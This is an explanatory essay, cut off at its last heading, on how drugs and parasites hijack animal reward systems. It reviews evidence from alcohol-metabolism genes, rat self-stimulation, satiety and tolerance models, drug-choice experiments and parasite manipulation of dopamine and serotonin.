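Two later variants, both common in East Asia, changed the experience of drinking. The liver turns ethanol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and then into harmless acetate. A variant of *ADH1B* speeds up the first step. A variant of *ALDH2* largely disables the second, so acetaldehyde builds up and causes flushing, nausea and a racing heart. Both variants greatly reduce the risk of alcohol dependence. The *ADH4* change helped apes to consume alcohol safely, whereas the *ALDH2* variant makes alcohol unpleasant, which comes closer to a defence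 against hijacking.

Selection seems to have favoured these variants. Hui Li, Bing Su and others have studied the East Asian *ADH1B* variant, which by one estimate spread 10,000 to 7,000 years ago, about when people there began to grow rice. In 2018 Yukinori Okada and colleagues found signs of selection near both genes in Japanese genomes within the past few thousand years. Protection from alcoholism is one possible reason, but some geneticists have suggested that acetaldehyde helped people fight infections. If so, protection from alcoholism was a by-product. Selection against smoking-related variants before tobacco reached Europe likewise can't have been a response to smoking.

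Culture can also weaken an inherited defence. In 1994 Susumu Higuchi and colleagues reported on the genes of 1,300 Japanese alcoholics. None had two copies of the protective *ALDH2* variant, but the share with one copy had risen from 2.5 per cent in 1979 to 13 per cent in 1992, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. Many more people had apparently learned to drink despite the discomfort as alcohol became a larger part of social life.

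### Bitter taste and cocaine

A 2025 experiment by Travis Philyaw, Adrian Rothenfluh and colleagues separated a drug's reward from the body's warning against it. Fruit flies learn to prefer alcohol, but they avoid sugar water that contains cocaine. The researchers found that cocaine strongly activates the flies' bitter-sensing neurons, including those on their legs, so a fly can detect the drug before it drinks. When they silenced these neurons, flies that had already been exposed to cocaine came to prefer sugar water containing a low dose of it within about 16 hours.

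This experiment gives both hypotheses some support. The flies have an effective defence against a plant poison, as the anthropologists would expect. But cocaine can reward the flies' brains, and once the researchers removed the warning, no other mechanism kept them away from the drug. The experiment doesn't show what would happen over a longer period or at higher doses.

People can bypass the same defence without genetic engineering. Someone who injects a drug never tastes it, and a capsule or a sweet drink hides the bitterness. Smoking bypasses the defence less completely, because smoke is harsh and many beginners feel sick.

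### Pure drugs and fast delivery

The hijack hypothesis is most convincing for purified drugs. *Classical and novel psychoactive substances* (2013) argues that distillation, purification and chemical manipulation have advanced faster than people could evolve defences against toxins. A person who chews coca leaves absorbs the cocaine over tens of minutes, and the leaves are bitter and bulky. Smoked cocaine reaches the brain within seconds, which gives the reward system a large, sudden signal closely tied to the act of smoking.

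Sullivan and colleagues object that neither the strength nor the speed of modern drugs is entirely new. Wild tobaccos generally contain more nicotine than the plants used in commercial cigarettes. Traditional users in many places chew drug plants with lime or ash, which helps the active chemical enter the blood through the lining of the mouth without first passing through the liver. Sullivan and colleagues think people may have done this for more than 100,000 years, but they base that estimate on how simple the methods are, not on remains of that age.

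They also argue that the most intensely pleasurable drugs are a poor basis for a general theory because few people take them. In a 2004 survey, 34 per cent of Americans had used tobacco in the past year and 11 per cent cannabis, compared with 2.4 per cent for cocaine and 0.2 per cent for heroin. This is a fair point about why people use drugs at all, but it is less relevant to harm, because a rare drug can still kill many of its users. Hagen and colleagues cite an estimate that a lethal dose of injected heroin is only about six times a typical one. More than 100,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in each year from 2021 to 2023, mostly from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl. If the brain does regulate its intake of poisons, the regulation fails badly when a tiny amount of a drug can kill before the user has time to feel ill.

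### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Much of the disagreement is about why some people don't take drugs. Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan say that the hijack hypothesis would gain support if children's reward systems produced an urge to take drugs that self-control or adult rules then held back. Their own hypothesis predicts that children have no such urge and strongly dislike drugs even where nobody warns them. Researchers can't ethically test this by giving children nicotine, but they could compare what children choose in societies that differ in how freely they let children have bitter drugs such as coffee, tea or betel nut.

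The fly results suggest that an animal can strongly dislike a drug's taste and still have a reward system that responds to the drug. If this is true of children, their low drug use would be evidence that taste protects them well, but little evidence about how their brains respond to drugs. Experiments in which animals can choose between a drug and another reward test the reward system more directly.

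A better trial of worm treatment would be easier to run. It would need more people than the Aka study, a count of the cigarettes each person smoked, and a measure of how fast each person broke down nicotine, which laboratories can estimate from the ratio of two by-products. If treated people smoked less while their metabolism stayed the same, the result would be hard to explain by hijacking alone. If they smoked just as much, the case for smoking as an evolved response to infection would be much weaker, although a permanent defence of the kind *Homo medicus* proposes would remain possible.

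## What stops an animal from chasing reward without limit?

Stimulating an animal's brain with electric current causes no bitter taste or vomiting, so it shows how a reward system behaves without those warnings. Some rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for current until they were exhausted, and others starved with food in reach. Most animals that find a powerful reward, and most people who try a drug, don't end up like this. Satiety, tolerance, learned expectation, competing rewards and, in people, foresight usually limit the pursuit. There is little evidence that any of these limits evolved to prevent hijacking. They seem to have evolved for other reasons and to protect animals as a side effect, which helps explain why some hijacks still succeed.

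### Rats that starved beside food

James Olds discovered brain self-stimulation by accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he was using a hand-held button to give a rat brief shocks to the brain when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner then reported that rats would work to stimulate themselves (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, 1954).

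In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) measured how often rats pressed a pedal that delivered a rewarding shock to the brain. Without the shock, a rat stepped on the pedal by accident about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. With it, the rate rose to at least 200 an hour, and reached 7,000 at the most effective brain sites. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger and body temperature, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats also crossed an electrified floor to reach the pedal, and they put up with far more painful shocks to the feet than hungry rats would for food.

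In 1965 the psychologists Routtenberg and Lindy let rats get food for only one hour a day, by pressing a lever. During that hour, a second lever stimulated their brains. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on the second lever that they starved to death. The short feeding time matters because the rats had to give up time for eating to stimulate themselves. A year earlier, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had given rats food and stimulation around the clock. Those rats stimulated themselves heavily for weeks but still found time to eat and sleep.

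One explanation for the starvation was that the current imitated the signal of a full stomach. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested this with 16 thirsty rats, which had 30 minutes a day to earn water on one lever or stimulation on another. Eight of them almost completely neglected the water, and the same eight neglected food in a repeat of the test. The researchers then switched off the stimulation lever and replayed each rat's own pattern of stimulation while the rat worked for food or water. If the current had imitated fullness, the rats should have eaten and drunk less, but they didn't. The eight rats had apparently chosen the stimulation because it was more rewarding.

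Conover and Shizgal (1994), in *Differential effects of postingestive feedback on the reward value of sucrose*, let rats choose between electrical brain stimulation alone and the same stimulation with sugar water delivered into the mouth. When the sugar water drained out of the stomach through a tube, the rats preferred the combination. When it stayed in the stomach, they preferred the combination only at the start of each session. A full stomach therefore seems to lower the value of the taste before the brain combines it with the electrical reward. The electrical reward is added after that point, so fullness does not reduce its effect.

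### Satiety

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a formal account of the brake that the current bypasses. They define an animal's drive as the distance between its present state and a set point, the ideal level of quantities such as blood sugar and temperature. Then

reward = drive before − drive after

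Their formula can be set so that, for a single quantity, drive equals the square of the shortfall. Suppose a mouse is 10 units short of energy and each food pellet supplies 2 units.

| Pellet | Shortfall before | Shortfall after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 8 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 2nd | 8 | 6 | 64 | 36 | 28 |
| 3rd | 6 | 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 4th | 4 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
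| 5th | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6th | 0 | 2 too many | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Each identical pellet is worth less to the mouse than the one before, and the sixth is unpleasant. The mouse also can't gain extra reward by starving itself and then eating. Losing 10 units of energy gives a total reward of −100, and eating them back gives +100. If the mouse values later rewards less than immediate ones, as animals generally do, starving and then eating is a net loss. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with this kind of discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set point.

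This protection depends on an accurate measure of what the food supplies. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that, because digestion is slow, the brain estimates a food's effect from its taste and feel in the mouth. Suppose a sweetener tastes like 2 units of energy but contains none. Every sip is worth 36, because the shortfall never shrinks. This continues until the animal learns the difference, as mice do with the help of sensors in the gut.

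A hijack that acts directly on the reward signal doesn't need to distort the estimate. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) let mice press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons with laser light. The mice did not slow down as they would after eating enough food. They did adjust how fast they pressed when the number of presses needed for each stimulation changed, so they may have been aiming for a particular rate of stimulation.

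Whether a need limits the hijack depends on where in the circuit the hijack acts. At some electrode sites, satiety still affects how much a rat presses the lever. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode near the front of the brain, pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had all 24. At some sites, rats pressed more when they were hungry. In one castrated rat, pressing at one site depended entirely on testosterone. The rat responded to a weak current after an injection of the hormone, but ignored a much stronger one after the hormone had worn off.

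There is a clear reason for satiety to evolve even without hijackers. In an essay he calls speculative, Tomasik (2014) points out that each extra unit of a resource adds less to fitness, so its reward should fall too. An animal without satiety or boredom might stay at even a genuine source until it died of exhaustion or thirst. Protection against fake sources looks like a side effect, but it is useful enough that Metoyer has tested satiable rewards in artificial agents.

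Drugs can also interfere with hunger and thirst themselves. In the study by Tan and colleagues, mice lost weight on cocaine or morphine, and a single dose of either drug made fasted mice eat less in their first half hour with food. During three days of withdrawal from repeated doses, mice that had fasted overnight still ate less than mice that had never had the drug. Normally, separate groups of neurons in the nucleus accumbens become active as a meal begins, continues and ends. In mice withdrawing from cocaine, this pattern broke down in one of the region's two main types of neuron.

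Rossi and Stutz's rats kept their appetite when they didn't have to work for the electrical stimulation. Tan's mice didn't have to work for their drugs either, but they ate less. Competition for the animal's time can't explain this drop, so the drugs seem to reduce appetite in a way that the stimulation did not.

### Tolerance

The body also adjusts to a repeated disturbance. In 1974 the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed opponent-process theory. As Redish explains it in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), a drug first produces a strong positive reaction, then a negative one as the body recovers. With repeated use, the positive reaction shrinks and the negative one grows.

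Suppose a first dose lifts a person's mood by 10 points and provokes an opposing reaction of 2. The person feels 8 points better while the drug lasts and 2 points worse just after it wears off. If the opposing reaction has grown to 8 after many doses, the same dose makes the person feel only 2 points better, then 8 points worse. Each dose is now less rewarding, but feeling worse afterward gives the person a new reason to take another.

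Some of this adjustment is learned. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a distinctive signal before each daily injection of alcohol, and over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance.

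This kind of learning can save an animal's life. In 1982 Shepard Siegel and colleagues gave rats a large dose of heroin. The dose killed 96 per cent of rats that had never had the drug and 32 per cent of experienced rats that received it in the room where they usually got the drug. When experienced rats received it in an unfamiliar room, 64 per cent died.

Tolerance does little to limit drug-taking, though. In a model that Vladimir Tsibulsky and Andrew Norman published in 1999, rats press a lever for cocaine whenever the amount in their bodies falls below a set level, which explains well why rats press less often when each dose is larger. In this model, the rats limit how much cocaine they have at any moment, but they keep taking it. Some of the brain's responses to drugs also grow with repeated use. When Tan and colleagues gave mice cocaine for five days, one group of neurons responded more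 strongly each day. This did not happen when they repeatedly gave mice food and water.

Cells adjust their sensitivity whenever a chemical signal stays too high or too low, whatever the cause. Animals also prepare for ordinary disturbances, for example by shivering at a cue that predicts cold or releasing insulin before a meal. Drug tolerance is most likely a by-product of these general mechanisms. It protects against overdose, but it can also make a drug harder to quit by making withdrawal unpleasant.

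### Learned expectation

Prediction errors normally limit how much value an animal attaches to a reward, as when the monkey's estimate of its fig tree settled at 10. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish worked out what would happen if a drug made it impossible for the error to reach zero. Leaving out the discounting of delayed rewards, his rule is that the error equals whichever of these is larger:

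reward − expectation + drug surge

drug surge

The surge is the extra dopamine that the drug releases by its chemical action. Suppose the reward is 10, the surge is 1, and the expectation rises by half of the error after each dose. When the expectation reaches 10, the next dose still gives an error of 1, so the expectation rises to 10.5, and it keeps rising by 0.5 with every dose. Counting from when the expectation was 10, it reaches 20 after 20 doses and 60 after 100.

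The expectation grows without limit because of the second line of the rule, where Redish assumes that no expectation, however high, can cancel the surge. If the surge were simply added to the ordinary error, the expectation would settle at 11, because 10 − 11 + 1 = 0, and the drug would be only a slightly better reward than the figs.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values really grow without limit, since the brain compensates for repeated drug use. He ran a version of his model in which each dose made dopamine about 1 per cent less effective. The values stayed finite, and the simulated user behaved in much the same way.

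The model explains well why the dopamine response to food fades once a cue predicts the food, while in rats trained to take cocaine, both the cue and the drug raised dopamine. *Disordered gambling* notes that tests of the idea in people have given less clear results.

A second prediction is that drugs should prevent blocking. Blocking occurs when a light already predicts food and an animal learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the food causes no prediction error. A drug should always cause an error, so the animal should learn about the tone. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking still occurred.

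Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, tested the central claim directly. They taught rats that one tone predicted sugar water and another remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid, and recorded how the same dopamine neurons responded to both tones. According to the model, the response to the drug's tone should grow to its maximum whatever the dose. The 21 neurons responded about equally to the two tones, even though the rats worked harder for the drug in a separate test.

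Opioids had instead made the neurons more responsive in general. Compared with neurons in rats that had never had the drug, they responded more strongly to the sugar tone, the sugar itself and even a tone that predicted nothing. A second experiment, in which rats pressed a lever for water with or without the drug, also found a general increase. This is strong evidence against runaway learning about opioid cues. Cocaine acts on dopamine more directly, so it has to be tested separately, but the blocking result also casts doubt on the model for cocaine.

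An animal that kept raising its estimate of a familiar fig tree would forage badly, which is enough to explain why prediction errors fall to zero as a reward becomes familiar. Nothing suggests that selection shaped them to resist drugs.

### Competing rewards

Routtenberg and Lindy's rats had two levers, but animals in many early drug experiments had only one and little else to do. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues offered rats a choice between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. Ninety-four per cent preferred the saccharin. The preference held at higher doses of cocaine and in rats with a history of steadily increasing cocaine use. Rats also preferred ordinary sugar to cocaine. Saccharin has no calories, so neither reward in the main experiment gave the rats any nutrition.

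Rhesus monkeys chose differently in a 1978 study by Thomas Aigner and Robert Balster, which let them choose between food and intravenous cocaine at regular intervals for eight days. They chose cocaine almost every time and lost weight. The two studies used different species, doses and alternatives to the drug, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

Social contact can also compete with drugs. Marco Venniro and colleagues reported in 2018 that rats with a history of taking methamphetamine or heroin almost always chose to open a door to another rat instead of taking the drug. This held even for rats that met the researchers' criteria for addiction. But when the researchers delayed the meeting or paired it with a shock, many of the rats went back to the drug.

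People usually have many alternatives to drugs, and most who try a drug do not become dependent on it. In 1994, James Anthony and colleagues used a national survey to estimate how many Americans who had tried each drug had ever been dependent on it. In 2011, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a later survey to estimate a user's lifetime chance of becoming dependent.

| Drug | Anthony and colleagues | Lopez-Quintero and colleagues |
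|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | – |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The second set of figures is higher partly because it includes dependence that had not yet developed. Neither set shows what would happen if everyone tried these drugs, because people who expect to lose control may avoid them.

A change of surroundings can make relapse much less likely. Lee Robins found that about a fifth of American soldiers had been addicted to heroin or other narcotics in Vietnam, but only about 5 per cent of those men became addicted again in their first year back in the United States. They had left behind cheap heroin and the stress of war, and returned to families, jobs and people who disapproved of the drug.

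Even people addicted to a drug buy less of it if the price rises enough. Redish describes how the amount people buy usually changes little as the price starts to rise, then falls quickly beyond some point. In addicted people, that point comes at a much higher price. People who can choose between cocaine and money also take less cocaine as the sum increases, which may be why some treatment programmes succeed by giving patients vouchers for staying off drugs.

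Any animal has to divide its time between eating, drinking, mating and avoiding danger, so it needs a way to compare rewards. This incidentally gives it some protection against drugs, but the strength of this protection depends on how rewarding the available alternatives are.

### Why people refuse drugs they expect to enjoy

Many people turn down heroin even though they believe it would feel wonderful, and they can do so even when no competing reward is present. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers an explanation in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He separates the part of the brain that plans from a simpler process that adjusts how desirable things seem to the planner. The planner chooses whichever plan currently seems most desirable. When a reward is better or worse than expected, the simpler process raises or lowers the desirability of whatever the planner was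 considering. On this account, a person ends up wanting sweets, friends and a good reputation, but not necessarily the reward signal that made them attractive.

Learning that the reward signal exists need not change this. A child discovers early that eating sweets is rewarding, and years later she learns that sweets work by activating certain neurons. Because eating sweets already predicts the reward, there is no prediction error, and the idea of activating the neurons gains no appeal of its own. This is blocking again, with a thought in place of the tone. Similarly, a person can know that heroin causes intense reward without feeling much pull towards it. But the first dose produces a large prediction error, and the desire can then grow quickly.

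Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has a weak drive for reward, which competes with their other desires, and almost nobody has one strong enough to exclude everything else.

A rival view is that people do pursue reward, but badly. Someone deciding about heroin imagines a few vivid outcomes, guesses how each would feel and takes a rough average. The thought of a parent's grief is painful enough to outweigh many hours of pleasure. If this is right, people who reason more accurately should pursue reward more consistently, and a drug with no bad consequences should tempt them most. But many careful thinkers give up pleasure, or even their lives, for people and causes they value. It is hard to test the two views against each other, because a vivid loss makes a plan look worse on both.

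In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into an "experience machine" that gave them any experiences they liked, while they believed it was all real. Many say no. Tomasik explains that they judge the machine by what they care about before they enter it. A parent, for example, could not look after their children from inside. People would be content after plugging in, but that doesn't count in the machine's favour when they decide. Some researchers have proposed that AI systems should likewise judge any change to their goals by their present goals.

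In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave for a real life they knew nothing about. Forty-six per cent chose to stay. People seem to refuse the machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have, and not only because they prefer reality. Byrnes's account would predict this attachment, though a simple dislike of change would have the same effect. In both versions, people only imagined the choice.

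Foresight also weakens as a temptation gets closer. People and other animals tend to value a reward at roughly its size divided by (1 + *k* × delay), where *k* measures impatience. Suppose a drug gives a reward of 50 today, abstaining gives a reward of 100 in three days, and *k* is 1 per day. Today the person values the drug at 50 and abstaining at 100 ÷ 4 = 25, so they take the drug. Ten days earlier, they valued the drug at 50 ÷ 11 ≈ 4.5 and abstaining at 100 ÷ 14 ≈ 7.1, so they intended to refuse it.

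One remedy is to commit to the better choice while it still looks better. Disulfiram, a medicine for alcohol dependence, imitates the effect of the East Asian *ALDH2* variant, so someone who takes it in the morning knows that a drink that evening will make them ill. Redish also cites experiments in which drug users who focused on specific future events valued delayed rewards more and used less of the drug. It is still unclear whether the exercise changed their impatience directly or engaged other decision processes.

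People can also learn a drug's dangers without trying it. Bennett Galef and colleagues found in 1983 that rats come to prefer foods they smell on another rat's breath, even when that rat is ill. People are much better at learning from each other what to avoid. In 1986 the basketball player Len Bias died after taking cocaine, and his death was very widely reported. The share of American high-school seniors who saw great risk in trying cocaine once or twice rose from 34 per cent that year to 48 per cent in 1987. The share who had used it in the past year fell from 12.7 per cent in 1986 to 5.3 per cent in 1990. Jerald Bachman and colleagues, who ran the survey, argued that the change in attitudes caused the decline in use, since students did not report that cocaine had become harder to get.

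Planning and learning from others help people with almost everything they do, from finding food to avoiding snakes, and no evidence links the evolution of either to drugs. Social learning can also harm the learner. For example, most smokers learned from friends that the first, unpleasant cigarettes were worth getting through.

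## How have parasites that manipulate behaviour shaped nervous systems?

Satiety, tolerance and foresight seem to protect animals from hijacking mostly by accident. If any nervous system has evolved defences to protect its signals, the most likely reason is parasites that change their hosts' behaviour. These parasites have interfered with such signals for millions of years, and many of the animals they control die. This manipulation is well documented in small animals, and biologists have proposed many defences against it, but there is little direct evidence that any feature of the brain evolved to resist it.

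### An opponent that evolves

A parasite, like a cuckoo, can evolve in response to its victims' defences. Some parasitic worms live in gammarids, small shrimp-like crustaceans, and need to reach the gut of a bird. They raise the gammarid's serotonin, which makes it swim towards the light, where birds can easily catch it. If gammarids that respond less to serotonin survive more often, that trait spreads. Worms that raise serotonin further, or that act on another chemical, then reach more birds and leave more offspring. The defence now prevents less harm, but its drawbacks for the gammarids are as great as before.

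*Invisible Designers* (Del Giudice, 2019) reports that parasites have independently evolved the ability to manipulate their hosts at least 20 times, and that fossil ants show fungi and worms were already doing so 30 to 50 million years ago. Manipulation can also evolve quickly, as Nina Hafer-Hahmann found in 2019 when she bred parasitic flatworms to manipulate their hosts more or less strongly.

### *Toxoplasma*, wasps and caterpillars

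*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in cats. It also infects rodents, which normally have an inborn fear of the smell of cats. Infected rats lose this fear, and some approach the smell. Del Giudice describes two mechanisms. Cysts in the brain release an enzyme that makes infected neurons produce more dopamine. In males, the parasite also raises testosterone, which increases vasopressin, another chemical messenger, in the medial amygdala, a part of the brain.

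The effect may be less precise than this suggests. According to *Comprehensive analysis of Toxoplasma gondii migration routes and tissue dissemination* (2025), infected mice also lose their fear of foxes and rats, and mice with more cysts show a greater change and more immune activity in the brain. General inflammation could explain much of this. *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection* (2021) notes that an anti-inflammatory drug reduces the behavioural changes. But it reports that some strains alter behaviour without leaving lasting cysts in the brain, and that blocking molecular changes in small brain regions can reverse the effect. Inflammation and more specific mechanisms may both contribute, and their importance may differ between rats and mice.

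The jewel wasp stings a cockroach directly in the brain, injecting venom that contains dopamine, opioid-like substances and chemicals that block receptors for octopamine, an insect relative of noradrenaline. The cockroach grooms itself vigorously for about half an hour while the wasp looks for a nest. It then becomes lethargic, lets the wasp bite off its antennae and follows the wasp to the nest, where the wasp's larva eats it.

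In the third case, caterpillars manipulate ants through what looks like a fair exchange. Caterpillars of many lycaenid butterflies feed ants a sugary secretion, and the ants protect them from predators. Hojo, Pierce and Tsuji (2015), in *Lycaenid Caterpillar Secretions Manipulate Attendant Ant Behavior*, found that ants that drank the secretion of one species walked less and had less dopamine in their brains. They were also more likely to become aggressive when the caterpillar pushed out a pair of tentacle-like organs. Reserpine, a drug that reduces dopamine, also made ants walk less, so the drop in dopamine probably explains why the ants that drank the secretion stayed near the caterpillar.

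The caterpillar is a parasite if the food it gives the ants is worth less to them than the time they spend guarding it, which Hojo and colleagues did not measure. Kudo, Aonuma and Hasegawa (2021), in *A symbiotic aphid selfishly manipulates attending ants via dopamine in honeydew*, describe a similar case in which both sides seem to benefit. They found dopamine in the sugary waste that aphids feed to ants, and ants given dopamine attacked a ladybird more. Selection would not favour resistance in an ant colony that benefits from guarding its aphids, even though the aphids are influencing its workers' brains.

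Most parasites that manipulate behaviour change how the host moves, what it fears or whether it tries to escape, rather than giving it a false reward, so they hijack the host in a looser sense than drugs do. They are still relevant here because they often act on dopamine and serotonin, which reward systems also use.

### How strong is the effect?

*The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* (Hafer-Hahmann, 2026) combined 207 studies of parasitic worms that enter their next host when it eats the current one. Worms ready to infect the next host changed the current host's behaviour or appearance by an average of 0.72 standard deviations in ways likely to get it eaten. Younger worms, which would die if a predator ate their host, had an average effect of 0.08, which was not clearly different from zero. We would expect this difference if the worms evolved to manipulate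 their hosts, since changes caused by sickness alone could begin before the worm is ready to move to its next host.

Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which suggests that striking results are more likely to be published. The true average is therefore probably lower than the reported one. Few studies tested whether predators caught more infected animals. Those that did found an effect of about 1.0 for mature worms, though the estimate was very uncertain.

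### Keeping parasites out of the brain

Del Giudice groups the possible defences into four kinds: restricting access to the brain, making manipulation more demanding for the parasite, making signals more complex, and making the brain more robust to interference.

The main example of restricted access is the blood–brain barrier, a layer of cells that controls what passes between the blood and the brain. In mammals it carries dopamine out of the brain but not in, so a parasite elsewhere in the body gains little by releasing dopamine into the blood. Brain cells may also have lost molecules that parasites use to enter cells. The brain contains very little of a sugar called Neu5Gc, even in vertebrates with plenty of it in other tissues, and this protects the brain from bacterial toxins that bind to the sugar.

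Parasites can go through the blood-brain barrier or around it. The parasite that causes sleeping sickness stimulates the release of immune signals that help immune cells enter the brain, and the parasite may enter by the same route. The jewel wasp stings through the barrier. A host can't close every gap, because its brain needs hormones from the blood and immune cells to fight infection. The barrier also keeps out ordinary poisons and germs, which would be enough reason for it to evolve even without parasites that manipulate behaviour.

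### Making signals expensive to fake

A host can also raise the amount of a chemical needed to change its behaviour, for example by having fewer receptors or by breaking the chemical down faster. The host then needs more energy for its own signals too, but the increase is usually a larger share of the parasite's energy because the parasite is much smaller. Suppose a signal takes 0.01 per cent of a host's energy, and a parasite has a thousandth as much energy as the host. Making the same amount of the chemical would take 10 per cent of the parasite's energy. If the host evolves to need twice as much, those shares rise to 0.02 per cent for the host and 20 per cent for the parasite.

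Hosts may also defend themselves by using signals that are toxic to make. Dopamine breaks down into compounds that damage proteins and DNA, and several of the small proteins that neurons use as signals can kill microbes. Del Giudice suggests that brains may have adopted some of these chemicals because a parasite that produced them would harm itself. This defence also damages the host's own dopamine neurons.

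The parasite's best response is to make the host produce the chemical, as *Toxoplasma* does with its enzyme. Some wasp larvae instead slow the breakdown of octopamine in their caterpillar hosts. Most known manipulators use indirect methods like these. The jewel wasp injects dopamine, but it is not much smaller than its victim and needs to inject it only once.

Del Giudice thinks that defences of this kind may have worked so well early in the evolution of brains that parasites switched to indirect methods. Selection should then have removed any of the now useless defences that were easy to reverse. The idea is hard to test because a successful defence might leave no trace.

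### Codes that are hard to break

Injecting serotonin into a gammarid reproduces the behaviour that parasitic worms cause, but raising dopamine in rats does not make them approach cats, and if anything makes them more cautious. One explanation is that rats' brains use more complex signals. Many neurons release two or more chemicals together, and some behaviours depend on the combination. Timing can also matter. One hormone that controls reproduction stimulates the ovaries and testes when the brain releases it in pulses, but suppresses them when its level stays high. To imitate these pulses, thousands of microbes would have to release the hormone together at the right rhythm.

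Chastain, Antia and Bergstrom (2012), in *Defensive complexity in antagonistic coevolution*, modelled how complexity in the immune system could protect a host. Del Giudice applies their model to the brain. In the model, the host uses several internal signals to respond to its surroundings. A parasite can raise, lower or leave alone each signal, but it can discover which changes help it only through mutation and selection. If the host's rules for responding are simple, each correct change helps the parasite a little, so it can evolve the full attack one step at a time. If the rules are more complex, changing one signal alone harms the parasite, and it gains only from the right combination of changes.

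They prove that a host can have rules under which a parasite benefits only if it changes every signal at once. The average time the parasite needs to do this grows exponentially with the number of signals, while the complexity of the host's rules grows only in proportion to that number. The table gives a simplified example, which assumes that one new parasite in 1,000 has a mutation that changes any given signal, and that parasites with only some of the changes die out immediately.

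| Signals that must change together | Chance per new parasite | Average wait, 1 million parasites per generation | Average wait, 1 billion parasites per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 generation | Less than 1 generation |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1,000 generations | 1 generation |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 1 million generations | 1,000 generations |

A very large parasite population can undo much of this protection. Chastain and colleagues add that if failed attempts also do the parasites little harm, such a population might in principle break the complex rules faster than the simple ones.

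The proof shows that such rules are possible, not that any animal uses them. A follow-up paper, *Defensive complexity and the phylogenetic conservation of immune control* (2012), offers some indirect evidence. The chemical signals that coordinate immune responses are very similar in mice and humans, whereas many genes for recognising pathogens have evolved quickly. We would expect this if complexity had stopped parasites from exploiting the control signals, leaving the host no need to change them. But signals that coordinate many kinds of cell might also stay the same because most mutations in them do damage. The paper argues against this explanation on the grounds that such a fragile system would not cope with most pathogens, but a system can cope well with infection and still be hard to alter safely.

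A parasite can respond to complex signalling in its host by changing several chemicals at once, as the jewel wasp does, or by altering which genes the host's cells use. Each extra signal also uses the host's energy and adds another part that can fail.

### Withstanding an attack

If a parasite gets past these defences, the host can still limit the damage, for example by having spare parts. Salathé and Soyer (2008), in *Parasites lead to evolution of robustness against gene loss*, simulated hosts whose cells passed a signal through a network of proteins. Each host started with the same four proteins, and each parasite interfered with one of them. Hosts reproduced more if their response stayed close to the original despite the interference, and parasites reproduced more if they disrupted it.

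In many runs the hosts evolved networks that still worked after losing any single protein. Neither ordinary selection for a constant response nor a changing environment that required different responses at different times produced this robustness. But in 40 per cent of the runs the hosts never escaped the parasites. More harmful parasites made escape less likely, because new kinds of network could not easily become established while parasites were attacking the parts shared with the old networks. When hosts did escape very harmful parasites, their networks tended to be more robust.

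The researchers then removed the parasites and let the hosts continue to evolve. Populations that had relied on duplicate proteins lost the duplicates and most of their robustness. Others had a layout that protected them without duplicates, and they kept it. A brain could likewise retain a defence against a parasite that disappeared long ago.

Another way to limit damage is the kind of feedback that produces drug tolerance. But strong feedback makes behaviour less flexible and can destabilise the system when conditions change quickly. A parasite may also attack the receptors that the feedback depends on.

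Del Giudice also suggests that brains may detect attacks, for example by shutting down a pathway whose activity suddenly becomes abnormal. This would cause false alarms. If the brain suppressed every unusually large burst of dopamine, an animal would learn less from finding an unusually good fig tree. Where nearly every animal has the same parasite, hosts could instead evolve a lower natural level of the chemical that the parasite raises. The few animals without the parasite would then have too little of that chemical.

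### Why dopamine stays exposed

Dopamine is an obvious target for parasites, but selection can't easily reduce the brain's dependence on it because many functions share it. Engineers call this arrangement a bow tie because many inputs pass through a small central knot to reach many outputs. A brain with separate chemicals for feeding, mating and escape would be harder to hijack, since a parasite would have to attack each one. But the animal would also find it harder to drop its food when a predator appeared, or to choose between a meal and a mate.

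The best way for a parasite to manipulate behaviour is often to target the chemicals that many neural functions share. Selection can add protection around these chemicals, but it can't remove them without disrupting every function that depends on them. Miroliubov, Lianguzova and Libersat (2025), in *Neural strategies in parasitic manipulation*, report that unrelated parasites have evolved to target similar neural pathways. The same weakness makes animals vulnerable to cocaine, which acts on neurons that also serve hunger and thirst.

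### When no defence evolves

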